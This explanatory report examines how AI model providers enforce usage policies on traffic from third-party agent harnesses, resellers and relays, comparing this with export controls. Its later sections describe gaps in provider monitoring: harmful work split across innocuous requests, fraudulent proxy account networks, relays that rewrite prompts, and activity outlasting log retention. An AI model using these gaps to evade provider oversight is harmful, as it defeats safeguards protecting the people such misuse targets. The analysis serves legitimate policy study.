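# Can AI model providers enforce end-use restrictions when third-party agent harnesses call their models?

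## End-use restrictions, agent harnesses and the comparison with export controls

An end-use restriction is a limit that a seller or government places on what a buyer may do with something after the sale. Governments have long put such limits on goods with both civilian and military uses. The companies that run proprietary AI models and sell access to them (model providers) now each publish a usage policy, or acceptable-use policy, which lists the uses they forbid and those they allow only on conditions. For example, the *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, forbids designing weapons, breaking into computer systems without permission and tracking people without their consent. The end use is what somebody finally does with a model's output, and the end user is the person or organisation that does it.

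Businesses and programmers usually buy access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its output. Some of these programs are agent harnesses, which call a model repeatedly, give it tools such as a web browser or a command line, and carry out the actions it chooses. Often the provider neither builds nor runs the harness. It may not know who is using the harness or why, though the provider's policy depends on both.

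### One request, followed from end to end

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, stores its session history there, and works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Suppose a user asks it to check the machines at twelve internet addresses for out-of-date software and report which ones an intruder could get into.

OpenClaw bundles the message with relevant history and descriptions of the available tools. It sends the bundle to the chosen provider as a standard API call, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The call carries the user's API key, a secret string that ties the request to a paying account. The model cannot scan anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model returns a structured request naming a tool and its settings, the customer's software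 runs the tool, and the next call sends the result back to the model. Here the model might first reply with a scanning command. OpenClaw runs it on the user's laptop and returns a list of open ports. The model then picks the next command, and some rounds later it writes the report.

Anthropic receives the account behind the key, the user's message, the tool descriptions, each command the model proposed and each result the harness sent back. It does not receive the tools' code, has to trust the returned results, and cannot see what happens to the report after delivery. Anthropic can run a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but it says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run. OpenClaw's developers wrote the software but need not take part in the exchange. The owner of the twelve machines may notice some odd traffic but has no obvious way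 to connect it with an AI model.

Anthropic forbids looking for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorisation and allows the same work with it. Whether a request complies therefore depends on whose machines are involved and what the vulnerability report is for, which only the user knows. Two people could send identical requests, one planning to break into the system and the other doing routine maintenance.

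### Five ways to reach the model

What the provider can find out depends more on which key is used than on which harness. OpenClaw's *Hosted models* lists direct APIs, enterprise clouds and gateways among the routes the same software can use, so the scanning request could arrive in several ways. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) makes the underlying point that the company that trains a model, the company that serves it and the person who queries it are generally different parties. The table sets out five arrangements.

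| Arrangement | Who holds the contract with the provider | Whom the provider can identify | Who can be cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local harness with the user's own key | The user | The user, as account holder | The user |
| Hosted product with its maker's key | The maker | The maker; its users only as coded identifiers, if the maker sends them | One identifier, or the maker and everyone behind it |
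| Router or authorised reseller | The intermediary, whose customers also accept the provider's terms | The intermediary; its customers mostly as coded identities | One coded identity, one customer (with the intermediary's help), or the intermediary |
| Cloud marketplace, as with Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The cloud customer | The cloud company knows the customer and handles the traffic; the provider receives no prompts or outputs | The cloud customer |
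| Unauthorised relay | Whoever opened the relay's accounts, often under false names | Often nobody reliably | One false account at a time |

Somebody who runs OpenClaw with their own Anthropic key is a direct customer of Anthropic, just as if they had written the software themselves. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, users supply their own key and choose a model separately. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer is responsible for all activity on the account and must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify its identity and its use of the service. Anthropic can look up the key to find which account ran the scan, though the name on the account may be false. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting flat-rate subscriptions power tools such as OpenClaw, but users could still reach Claude by paying through the API or a pay-as-you-go scheme, according to Axios' *The AI agent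 buffet is closed*. If Anthropic cuts off a user, they can still point the same harness at another company's model or at one running on their own hardware.

Suppose a startup runs the harness on its own servers and sells security check-ups through a website. Every request carries the startup's key, so a thousand clients can look like one customer. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a partial remedy. The developer attaches a "safety identifier" to each request, usually a scrambled email address or user number. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same person, though not who the person is, and can block that identifier without blocking the startup's other clients. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them.

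Without an identifier for the end user, OpenAI penalises the whole organisation. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. Blocking one person also depends on the developer, whom OpenAI asks to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI currently describes these individual blocks as covering suspicious biological or chemical activity, so they might never affect the scanning startup. OpenAI also relies on developers to identify end users, even though developers earn money from them. *Safety best practices* advises developers to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further.

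**A router or authorised reseller.** OpenRouter sells prepaid credits and forwards requests to models from many providers. Its *Terms of Service*, dated August 2026, require customers to accept each model's terms and to hold their own customers to them, which lawyers call a flow-down. OpenRouter also reserves the right to cut off a customer when a model provider asks. The provider learns little about that customer. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the company sends a hashed identity to providers and never the raw user identifier. If a developer supplies no identifier for individual users, all of them share one identity, and one person's violation can get the whole account blocked. OpenRouter also tries to report the country a request came from, but warns that it cannot always do so accurately. If the startup had built its product on OpenRouter, the scanning request would pass through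 two companies before it reached Anthropic, and neither would necessarily tell the next one who the client was.

Amazon Bedrock is a marketplace where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many companies. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names Anthropic as the seller of the Claude models there, so customers agree to Anthropic's own terms. But AWS handles the requests and sees the traffic. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules and the model providers' rules, question customers by email and suspend their access.

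Who can read customers' prompts and outputs on Bedrock has changed within months. In June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 had to let AWS send this data to Anthropic, which would keep it for 30 days and could have people review it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now calls that setting a legacy one. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access to the model, but AWS now stores and reviews the data and Anthropic receives none of it, according to the European cloud edition of AWS's *Data retention*. Customers can also buy a version of Claude through AWS that Anthropic operates itself, with the data processed outside AWS's boundary, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains. Two companies can therefore use the same model through AWS while Anthropic handles the traffic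 of only one of them.

An **unauthorised relay** resells or forwards access to a model without the provider's permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access on their own credentials, do not document their upstream route and get round regional restrictions. These services had appeared in 187 research papers, and individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the services. The provider has a contract with an account that may not belong to a real person, and the end user has no contract with the provider.

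Relays also make the provider's records less trustworthy. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, explain that such a service decrypts each request before passing it on, so it can rewrite the instructions, switch models or edit the answer. They tested 20 services, without limiting the sample to unauthorised ones. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than the official API did for identical requests. The test could not establish whether the extra tokens came from added text or odd accounting. If text was added, the provider's log contains words that the user never wrote. Some requests may also never reach the named model. When Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three services, 11 failed a check of model identity.

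Banning accounts one by one does little against an operator who expects it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the traffic of unrelated customers to make detection harder. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic still traced some of the traffic to particular AI laboratories.

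### How dual-use export control works

A dual-use item is a good, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on most such items. Its rules restrict sales to embargoed destinations, to prohibited end users and for prohibited end uses. For example, an American company might want to sell advanced chips to a foreign distributor that says it will supply a hospital group. The hospitals would use the chips to process scans, but a weapons laboratory could use the same chips for simulations.

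The company first looks up its product on the control list, a government catalogue that describes controlled items by their technical properties. Whether it needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. If it needs one, officials review the application and may refuse it or attach conditions. Officials or the company may also want an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the final user and purpose and promises not to pass the goods on without permission. The company separately checks the distributor, the hospital group and anyone else in the deal against government lists of restricted parties.

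All of this relies on documents, which a buyer can falsify, so BIS also makes end-use checks by visiting foreign buyers before it grants a licence or after the goods have shipped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. An analyst uses shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports to pick out a risky transaction. Staff notify the foreign government or the company and arrange a date. An officer then visits the site, tries to account for the item and confirm its use, and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer would not cooperate or the business could not be found. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, this was the outcome of 94 of 676 checks relating mainly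 to Russia or Belarus. An unfavourable rating should lead to an investigation. After an unverified rating, the analyst nominates the parties for a published Unverified List.

The rules also apply after the goods leave the United States. If the distributor ships the chips on to a third country, that is a re-export and may need American permission. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorised user, place or purpose. One common worry is transshipment, in which goods pass through an intermediary country on the way to their real destination.

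### Where the comparison holds, and where it breaks

End-use restrictions on models closely resemble export controls at the point of sale. BIS and a model provider both deal with a buyer they can see, but the party they are worried about may be two or three steps further down the chain. A foreign distributor is in much the same position as a router or a hosted product, and a promise about the final user is only as reliable as whoever makes it. Inspecting the item does not settle the matter either, since a chip or a vulnerability scan can be harmless or dangerous depending on who has it. The two regimes also overlap in law, because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from providing access to people, in places or for uses where US export and sanctions law prohibits it.

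An exporter usually has no means of switching off a chip after selling it, and once BIS has granted a licence, it has to send someone to check how the chip is being used. A proprietary model stays on servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, so one of them can refuse each new request. In the scanning example, Anthropic could stop the work after the fourth command, before any report existed. It could also notice a change in behaviour that paperwork at the start would not have revealed.

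That advantage applies to the service but not to the outputs it has already produced. Once delivered, a report, program or answer is beyond the provider's control, much like an exported chip, and is easier to copy. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer also owns it. In February 2026, Anthropic described distillation campaigns, which used Claude's outputs to train other models. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but closing accounts could not bring the outputs back. Withdrawing access should therefore work best against uses that need a steady supply of new requests, such as an agent that monitors people every day. It does much less to stop someone who needs only one good answer.

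Providers and export-control officers also see different things. A provider that handles the traffic can read the text of each request as it arrives, but it can't do the equivalent of visiting the hospital to see whether the chips are in the racks. An officer can, but sees the site only on the day of the visit. Scale adds to the difference. Ansari points out that identity checks proposed for AI training assume large, identifiable customers with long-running computing jobs, whereas requests to a finished model are numerous, small and often generated by other programs.

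Finally, a provider lacks a state's powers. BIS can issue legally binding licence refusals, work through embassies and foreign governments, and support criminal cases. Anthropic can question a customer, suspend the account and go to arbitration, where its terms cap most damages at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Unlike BIS, it also loses revenue when it turns a customer away. But Anthropic needs far less proof to act. It may suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes that a customer or one of the customer's users is breaking the rules. The Inspector General estimates that a BIS case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close.

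## What usage policies and contracts require of intermediaries

Anthropic can suspend a customer on a reasonable belief because the customer agreed to this when it opened its account. Nearly everything else a provider can demand of an app maker, router or reseller also depends on someone having accepted an agreement. New usage policies from Anthropic and OpenAI took effect in November 2026. Together with the companies' commercial terms, they show how far down the chain the agreements reach.

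### Whom the policies cover

Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including developers, customers of cloud platforms and authorised resellers, and end users of other companies' products built on Claude. The current version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover any use of OpenAI's services but do not list the kinds of user in the same way.

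A published usage policy binds people only if they accept a contract that includes it, and one person may accept more than one such contract. Anthropic, for example, has consumer terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans and commercial terms for businesses and API customers, so a programmer with both a subscription and an API key has accepted two contracts with the company.

A large customer may also be working under an older policy than the one on the website. OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses and developers, in its May 2025 version, generally exempts orders that a customer signed before OpenAI announced a change. If the documents conflict, the signed order comes first and the usage policies come last. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) likewise confirms that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. So a new restriction may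 reach a big company only when it renews. (The Services Agreement has a later version dated January 2026. It keeps the customer's responsibility for its affiliates and for trade law, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.)

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to hold users responsible for what their agents do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) announced changes on agentic use that took effect in September 2025. Under the current policy, users must make sure that the agents they "build or deploy" comply, including when those agents act through tools, browsers and connected systems. That wording seems to cover both a startup that builds an agent and a client that deploys it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what OpenAI's own agentic features do for them, and for supervising those features in proportion to the possible consequences. For an outside harness,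 OpenAI can rely on its general rule that customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. These clauses establish who is responsible once someone has traced an action to an account, but the tracing is often harder.

Some uses are allowed only if the customer meets conditions that the provider can't see being met, such as human review after the model has answered. Anthropic requires a qualified person with authority to change Claude's recommendation to review it before a company uses it to reject a job applicant or refuse a loan. The company must also tell the applicant that AI was involved. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes decisions in similar areas without human review.

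### Resellers, routers and approval in advance

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to resell the service without the company's express approval, or to help anyone else try to. The Usage Policy also bans reselling, proxying or otherwise providing access to Claude through unauthorised means. Its examples are services that route requests through consumer subscriptions and services that misrepresent the product or client making the request. The second example would cover a harness that falsely identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude Code to run on a subscription. Anthropic restricted this kind of access earlier in 2026.

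OpenAI prohibits customers from reselling or leasing access to their accounts, and from buying, selling or transferring API keys. Since 20 November it has also required anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to its models, to get prior approval. An application does not need approval just because one of its features uses OpenAI's models.

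OpenAI has thus brought back advance review for intermediaries, though not for ordinary apps, four years after dropping it. According to the changelog in its usage policies, in October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their apps. The next month it stopped requiring them to register apps at all, and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead.

The boundary between using OpenAI's models to power a feature and giving users direct access to them will probably cause disputes. If an agent product lets users pick a model and ask for anything they like, its maker could say that the models merely power a feature, while OpenAI could reply that the feature amounts to direct access. A hosted version of a general-purpose harness seems to fit either description, and the policy contains no test for deciding between them.

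### What happens after a breach

The table compares three contracts. The third is a version of OpenAI's agreement for US government customers, which the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026.

| | Anthropic's commercial terms | OpenAI's Services Agreement (May 2025) | OpenAI's US government terms (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty concerning end users | Customer and users may use the service only within the policy | Customer must not permit end users to break the policies | Same as May 2025 |
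| Information the provider can demand | Answers to reasonable requests, including about identity and use | Accurate account details | Accurate account details; some API customers must report spikes in serious abuse |
| Suspension for breaking the policy | Yes, for a breach by the customer or any user | Yes, for a breach by the customer | Subject to the government's contract-dispute procedure |
| If an outsider sues the provider over forbidden use | Customer defends the provider and pays, without a cap | Same | No such duty |

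Suspension is the penalty a provider can impose by itself. OpenAI can also ask a customer to suspend a single end user's account, and can suspend it directly if the customer is slow to act. But this applies only to accounts within the customer's OpenAI account, such as an employee's login to a company workspace. People who use a third-party app usually have no such account.

The financial clauses are probably weaker than they look. The uncapped duty in the last row arises only when a third party brings a claim, and it is worth no more than the customer can pay. Without such a claim, the damages OpenAI can recover are capped at a year's fees, much as Anthropic's are, unless the customer was grossly negligent or wilfully broke the rules. A small app's fees for a year might not cover even the initial legal costs. Both companies reserve the right to seek a court order to stop misuse, which would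 be more useful against a reseller, provided they know who the reseller is.

Providers may apply different terms to government customers. Anthropic says it may tailor use restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate to limit the harm. OpenAI requires review and approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and may make case-by-case exceptions that cover only the approved partner, use and conditions. The published usage policies therefore do not reliably show what a particular agency may do.

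Agencies are also harder to cut off. OpenAI's US government terms remove policy violations from the ordinary grounds for suspension and require it to keep providing the service while a dispute is pending. OpenAI can still act quickly in a "security emergency", which the terms define broadly, to include any use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm. Anthropic's terms for agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, in a 2025 copy, are less consistent. One clause lets Anthropic suspend or terminate service over a breach by any user, as far as the law permits, while another requires it to keep performing until a claim is resolved. Changes to the Usage Policy generally don't apply until the agency's next order. These clauses had practical consequences in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over permitted uses.

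Outsiders can learn little about how often providers use these powers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. Two of these cover how a company enforces its acceptable-use policy and whether it publishes enforcement statistics. The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and how people use models after release was among the areas where companies disclosed least. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

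Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators between editions, so the fall does not measure growing secrecy alone. In the part on usage policies, they replaced questions about justifying enforcement decisions and hearing appeals with questions about the frequency of enforcement and regional differences. They also had to gather Anthropic's information themselves. Even a company that published every ban would omit the violators it never caught.

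### Flow-down, and why a contract stops at its parties

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, a principle called privity. If Anthropic has a contract with a startup, and the startup has one with a client, the client's promises are to the startup, so Anthropic normally cannot sue the client for breaking the Usage Policy. The terms of xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, state that they create no direct contract between xAI and its customers' end users, and that each customer is responsible to xAI for all of its end users.

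Anthropic states that its policy applies to end users, but under the doctrine of privity, a contract usually binds only the parties to it. Anthropic can cut off an end user who has accepted none of its terms by refusing the requests, but that person has probably not broken a contract with Anthropic.

A flow-down clause, such as the one in OpenRouter's terms, is the usual way to extend a model provider's restrictions to an intermediary's users. Anthropic's and OpenAI's general terms are looser, holding the customer responsible for what its users do but mostly letting the customer decide how to control them.

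Anthropic's terms for customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud once required "reasonable efforts" to make end users comply (Anthropic, 2024). Its older terms for Amazon Bedrock and an earlier version of its general commercial terms had the same wording. The current commercial terms omit it and provide only that customers and their users may use the service in compliance with the policy. This change probably helps Anthropic in a dispute, since a customer can no longer defend itself by showing that it tried. It also removes an instruction to do something about users' compliance. The commercial terms still require customers to warn users that Claude's factual claims may be wrong, but not to show them the Usage Policy.

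Providers can write stricter terms that customers must pass on to their end users. For example, OpenAI sells a feature that creates synthetic voices from a written description. Customers who use it must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, may not copy a real person's voice without express consent, and must require their end users to follow the same rules.

The most detailed example is an addendum for customers in OpenAI's environment for FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. There OpenAI tells API customers what to do:

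- End users whose content goes to the model must be internal, or must log in through an approved method.
- Chat applications must stick to set topics or trusted documents.
- The customer must run moderation software, and notify OpenAI of notable spikes in serious abuse.
- If outsiders can generate code, the customer must monitor for misuse. A person must review code before it goes into production.

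A provider could check several of these duties by asking for login records or moderation settings, which is much easier than checking a general promise not to permit misuse. But the duties burden small developers, who have to build all this, and a general-purpose agent could hardly meet the rule about topics. That may be why OpenAI asks this of customers in a special government environment rather than of all customers.

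### One prohibition, from provider to end user

Anthropic bans tracking people's movements, communications or online activities without their consent. Suppose a software company builds a research assistant on Claude through Amazon Bedrock and sells it to HR departments. A manager at one client uses it every morning to collect a former employee's posts and guess where she is working.

When the software company takes Claude on Bedrock, it accepts Anthropic's terms, so it has consented to the ban and had a chance to read it. Anthropic can question the company, but even at this stage its commercial terms give it no right to inspect the company's records or visit its offices. Anthropic also needs a reason to ask. AWS holds the prompts and outputs, and the older Bedrock terms entitled Anthropic only to usage data, such as how much a customer was using or notice that somebody had submitted harmful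 content. A polite request to summarise a woman's public posts might never trigger such a notice.

The manager has agreed to the software company's terms. If those terms copy the ban on tracking, she has broken a promise to that company. If they don't, she may have made no relevant promise to anyone. She may not know that Anthropic is involved. Anthropic requires a consumer-facing chatbot, or an agent that communicates directly with external users, to disclose that it is an AI, but says the disclosure need not identify Anthropic, Claude or the model. So the policy counts her as a user, but the software company is the one that signed, and she may have neither agreed to the ban nor been told whose policy it is.

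Anthropic has no contractual right to question the manager. It can ask the software company, which can check its logs if it kept any and its contract with the client allows it. The software company may prefer not to investigate, since the client pays it.

If the tracking is discovered, the software company can close the manager's account. If it refuses, the company and all its innocent clients can lose access to Claude. Neither step retrieves the reports that the manager has already saved or passed to a private investigator. OpenAI's agreement covers slightly more, because it forbids customers to use outputs, as well as the service, in ways that break its policies. A customer who misuses an old output is therefore still in breach, but the investigator is not, because they never signed the agreement.

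Although the rule exists to protect people like the former employee, she has no contractual remedy because she is not a party to any agreement in the chain. OpenAI's agreement also expressly rules out third-party claims. She might have a claim under privacy or harassment law. If she sued Anthropic, the software company might have to defend Anthropic and pay the judgment.

### Why a harness author may have agreed to nothing

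Each party in that example except the former employee had bought or used something, but the developer of an open-source harness might not have. She writes and publishes the code, and other people run it with their own API keys. She is not a "user" under Anthropic's definition because she submits no inputs when they run it, and she is not the customer because the accounts are theirs. OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries does not cover her either, because it applies to those who "operate" a platform or service.

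Most harness developers test their software, which requires an account and so makes them customers bound by the provider's terms. Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to resell the service, reverse-engineer it or build a competing product with it. A developer who added a feature for pooling and reselling accounts could well be in breach. But she would have no general duty to stop strangers from using an ordinary harness for surveillance. The obvious sanction is to close her account, but thousands of copies of the program would still work with other people's keys.

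A provider can get harness authors to agree to a contract by offering them something they want. OpenAI lets developers add a "Sign in with ChatGPT" button, which connects a user's ChatGPT account to an outside tool. Developers who use it accept a separate set of terms. Anthropic applies a further policy to software listed in its directories. This gives authors who want the button or the listing something to lose, but authors who are content to have users paste in an API key can do without both.

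### What export control adds to a promise

An end-user statement is more specific than a usage policy. It concerns one sale, so an official or exporter can check it against other information they have. An API customer accepts a long list of forbidden uses, most of them irrelevant to that customer, and usually declares no purpose. OpenAI's old app reviews were closer to an end-user statement.

The larger difference is that US re-export rules apply even to people who never agreed to them. A trader in a third country who has signed nothing for the exporter or for BIS can still break US law by shipping American chips on without a required licence. BIS may struggle to catch or punish him, but not being a party to an agreement is no defence. Model providers have no equivalent rule that binds whoever receives an output.

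The European Union has combined the two methods by using public law to make companies write private restrictions. Since 20 March 2024, Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, part of the EU's sanctions on Russia, has required exporters of certain goods to most countries outside the EU to forbid their buyers, by contract, to re-export the goods to Russia or for use there. The duty covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", such as chips, that Russia needs for its weapons. The contract must include adequate remedies, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority.

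Exporters do not need a clause for sales to listed partner countries, which include the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Public contracts with foreign authorities and international organisations are also exempt. Contracts from before 19 December 2023 had a transition period, which ended a year later at the latest.

The European Commission's optional model clause for exporters requires the buyer to make its best efforts to stop resellers further down the chain from defeating the ban, and to run a monitoring system to detect such conduct. If the buyer breaches the clause, the exporter can end the contract and claim a penalty, which the parties set as a percentage of the contract's value or the price of the goods. Anthropic's former "reasonable efforts" wording was a much weaker version of the first duty. Its current commercial terms do not require a monitoring system, set a fixed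 penalty, or require anyone to report a breach to a public authority.

Even so, Article 12g does not overcome privity. The exporter can enforce the clause against its buyer, but a second buyer is bound only if the first one passed the restriction on. Evidence of compliance or effect is scarce, partly because the rule requires little reporting. Exporters must report breaches they discover but have no general duty to file the clauses they sign, so outsiders can't easily count them, and a count would not show whether buyers obeyed. In June 2024, three months after the duty began, the EU adopted a further rule that went beyond contract wording. From that December, sellers of the high-priority items had to assess the risk of diversion to Russia and put controls in place to reduce it.

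### Does export law reach an API call?

Providers have to rely mainly on their contracts, because export law mostly doesn't treat a model's answers as exports of the model. In an advisory opinion of January 2009, BIS said that supplying computing capacity over the internet is a service, and that its export rules apply when the provider sends controlled software or technology to the user. A person who queries Claude receives text, and the model stays on the server. Similarly, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, but it did not treat ordinary queries as exports of those weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

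US law makes exceptions for some end uses. Americans may need a licence to support foreign work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if they export no controlled item. BIS warned in May 2025 that this requirement could apply to cloud companies that knowingly let certain customers train AI models for such purposes. A model's answer might itself count as an export if it contained controlled technology. But these rules depend heavily on what the seller knows, and a provider three steps from the end user may know very little.

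The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would let BIS control remote access to controlled items as well as their shipment. It mainly responds to Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, so if it were enacted, BIS would still have to decide whether and how to apply it to calls to a finished model.

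China proposed a similar distinction in October 2026, in draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but excludes access through websites, apps and APIs, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company would therefore be covered if it put a restricted model on a server in Singapore, but apparently not if it served the same customers from a server in Beijing.

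Sanctions law reaches further because it can forbid services as well as shipments. American companies generally may not serve people on the US sanctions list, even if nothing crosses a border. In October 2025 the EU banned its businesses from providing AI services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. Providers pass the work of compliance on to their customers. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer guarantees that none of its end users is in a country under US embargo or on a restricted-party list, and that it will meet any "know your customer" duties that apply to them. The guarantee applies even if the customer never asks its users who or where they are.

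## What a provider can detect in API traffic

A customer may guarantee that none of its users is under sanctions or tracking a former employee, but the provider can enforce that guarantee only after someone discovers a breach. The customer and its users have little reason to report one, so the provider mostly has to find it in the traffic.

### One request, field by field

Suppose a startup sells security check-ups and runs an agent harness on its own servers with its own Anthropic key. A client who says she owns a bakery has asked the harness to find vulnerable machines, and it is about to make its fourth call to Claude. In the basic form of the API, the model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time. A late call therefore contains much more evidence than an early one, unless the harness has trimmed the history.

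| Part of the request | In this example | Limits as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | An instruction to scan only machines the client owns | Anthropic can't tell whether the startup checks ownership |
| Tool descriptions | A port scanner and a command line | They give a tool's name, purpose and settings; a command line can do almost anything |
| Messages | The client's request and Claude's earlier replies | The harness assembles them and may shorten or rewrite them |
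| Tool results | Machine names and open ports | They come from the startup's server, and Anthropic can't confirm them |
| Account and network data | The startup's key, billing details and server address | They describe the startup and not its client |
| End-user identifier | A code for this client | The startup chooses whether to send one |

Tool results are often the most revealing part of a request. If an agent is supposedly scanning a bakery's network but the results include machine names that suggest a hospital, something is odd. The scan may still be innocent, because the client might also run an IT business that looks after the hospital. Anthropic has a reason to ask, but it can't tell from the request alone whether the scan is legitimate.

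Network data would be more useful if the client ran the harness herself, because her computer would then connect to Anthropic, though perhaps through a service that hides its IP address. Providers can also examine signals from the software that sends requests, which mattered when they restricted third-party harnesses in 2026.

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's safety identifier is a user ID in the request's metadata, which open-source libraries support. LangChain4j's *Class AnthropicMetadata* describes the ID as an opaque value that Anthropic may use to help detect abuse. Developers can choose whether to send IDs, and Anthropic asks them to scramble any they send. A user of two companies' products will probably have a different ID in each.

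### What stays out of view

The harness could run a different command from the one Claude proposed, or carry out steps that were not in its requests to the model. Anthropic would know about these actions only if the harness included them in a later request.

A harness can also divide a job among several models. It might use Claude for planning, another company's model for coding and a small model on the user's own machine for anything sensitive. Each provider sees only its own part, and no provider sees the part done locally. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, add that model developers can't foresee all the ways others will use their models. Once somebody works out how to build an effective harness, the method spreads freely. A provider that has tuned its detectors to familiar harnesses may therefore soon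 encounter one that behaves differently.

The provider also can't see the finished report or verify a stated purpose. The bakery owner could paste in a letter of permission from the hospital, and Claude could judge whether it looked plausible, but somebody would have to contact the hospital to find out whether it was genuine.

### Four layers of monitoring

Providers begin with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of forbidden content while the request is in progress. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and the user receives nothing if a check fails. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put similar real-time blocks on its most capable models for activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

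Providers can also check an account's history. One request about a network intrusion might come from a student, but fifty over a week, each building on the last, look more like an operation. Harmful work can also be split into requests that look harmless. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example in which each request reads like ordinary research, and the harmful pattern appears only when someone reads them together.

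This layer of detection needs stored data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Google keeps them for 55 days for its Gemini API, according to *Abuse monitoring*. A slow enough operation could last longer than either period.

Knowing what to look for in the history is also hard. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the actor's intent and skill, the help the model could give and the likely impact. The number of attack techniques an actor used was only weakly correlated with the account's score (r = 0.27), and the actor's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28). The actors behind the riskiest accounts differed from the others by using Claude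 for hands-on work inside networks they had already broken into. A rule that counts suspicious topics would therefore rank many accounts wrongly.

The third layer links accounts, for example through a shared payment method, network address or pattern of requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the most sophisticated misuse can span many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is not enough.

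Finally, providers can have people investigate. Google Cloud allows authorised employees to read flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain, and it may suspend the customer if the behaviour continues or is severe. Investigators can do things a classifier can't, such as look up the hospital's machines or compare an account with reports from security companies. Anthropic found the 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. That number doesn't give a detection rate, because the sample leaves out the accounts Anthropic missed.

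Shared keys and zero data retention affect the four layers differently.

| Layer | Many users behind one key | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Still score each request, but without the individual's record | Still run |
| Account history | Mixes everyone's activity unless the developer sends identifiers | May shrink to a list of past classifier results |
| Links between accounts | Payment and network data lead to the intermediary | Account data remains, but there is no stored text to compare |
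| Human investigation | Has to ask the intermediary who the user is | Has no text to read unless the customer supplies it |

### Blocking one user and not the whole product

Suppose one of a startup's thousand clients is preparing a break-in. Without client identifiers, that client's requests are mixed in with everyone else's, and Anthropic may never notice that twenty of them came from the same client.

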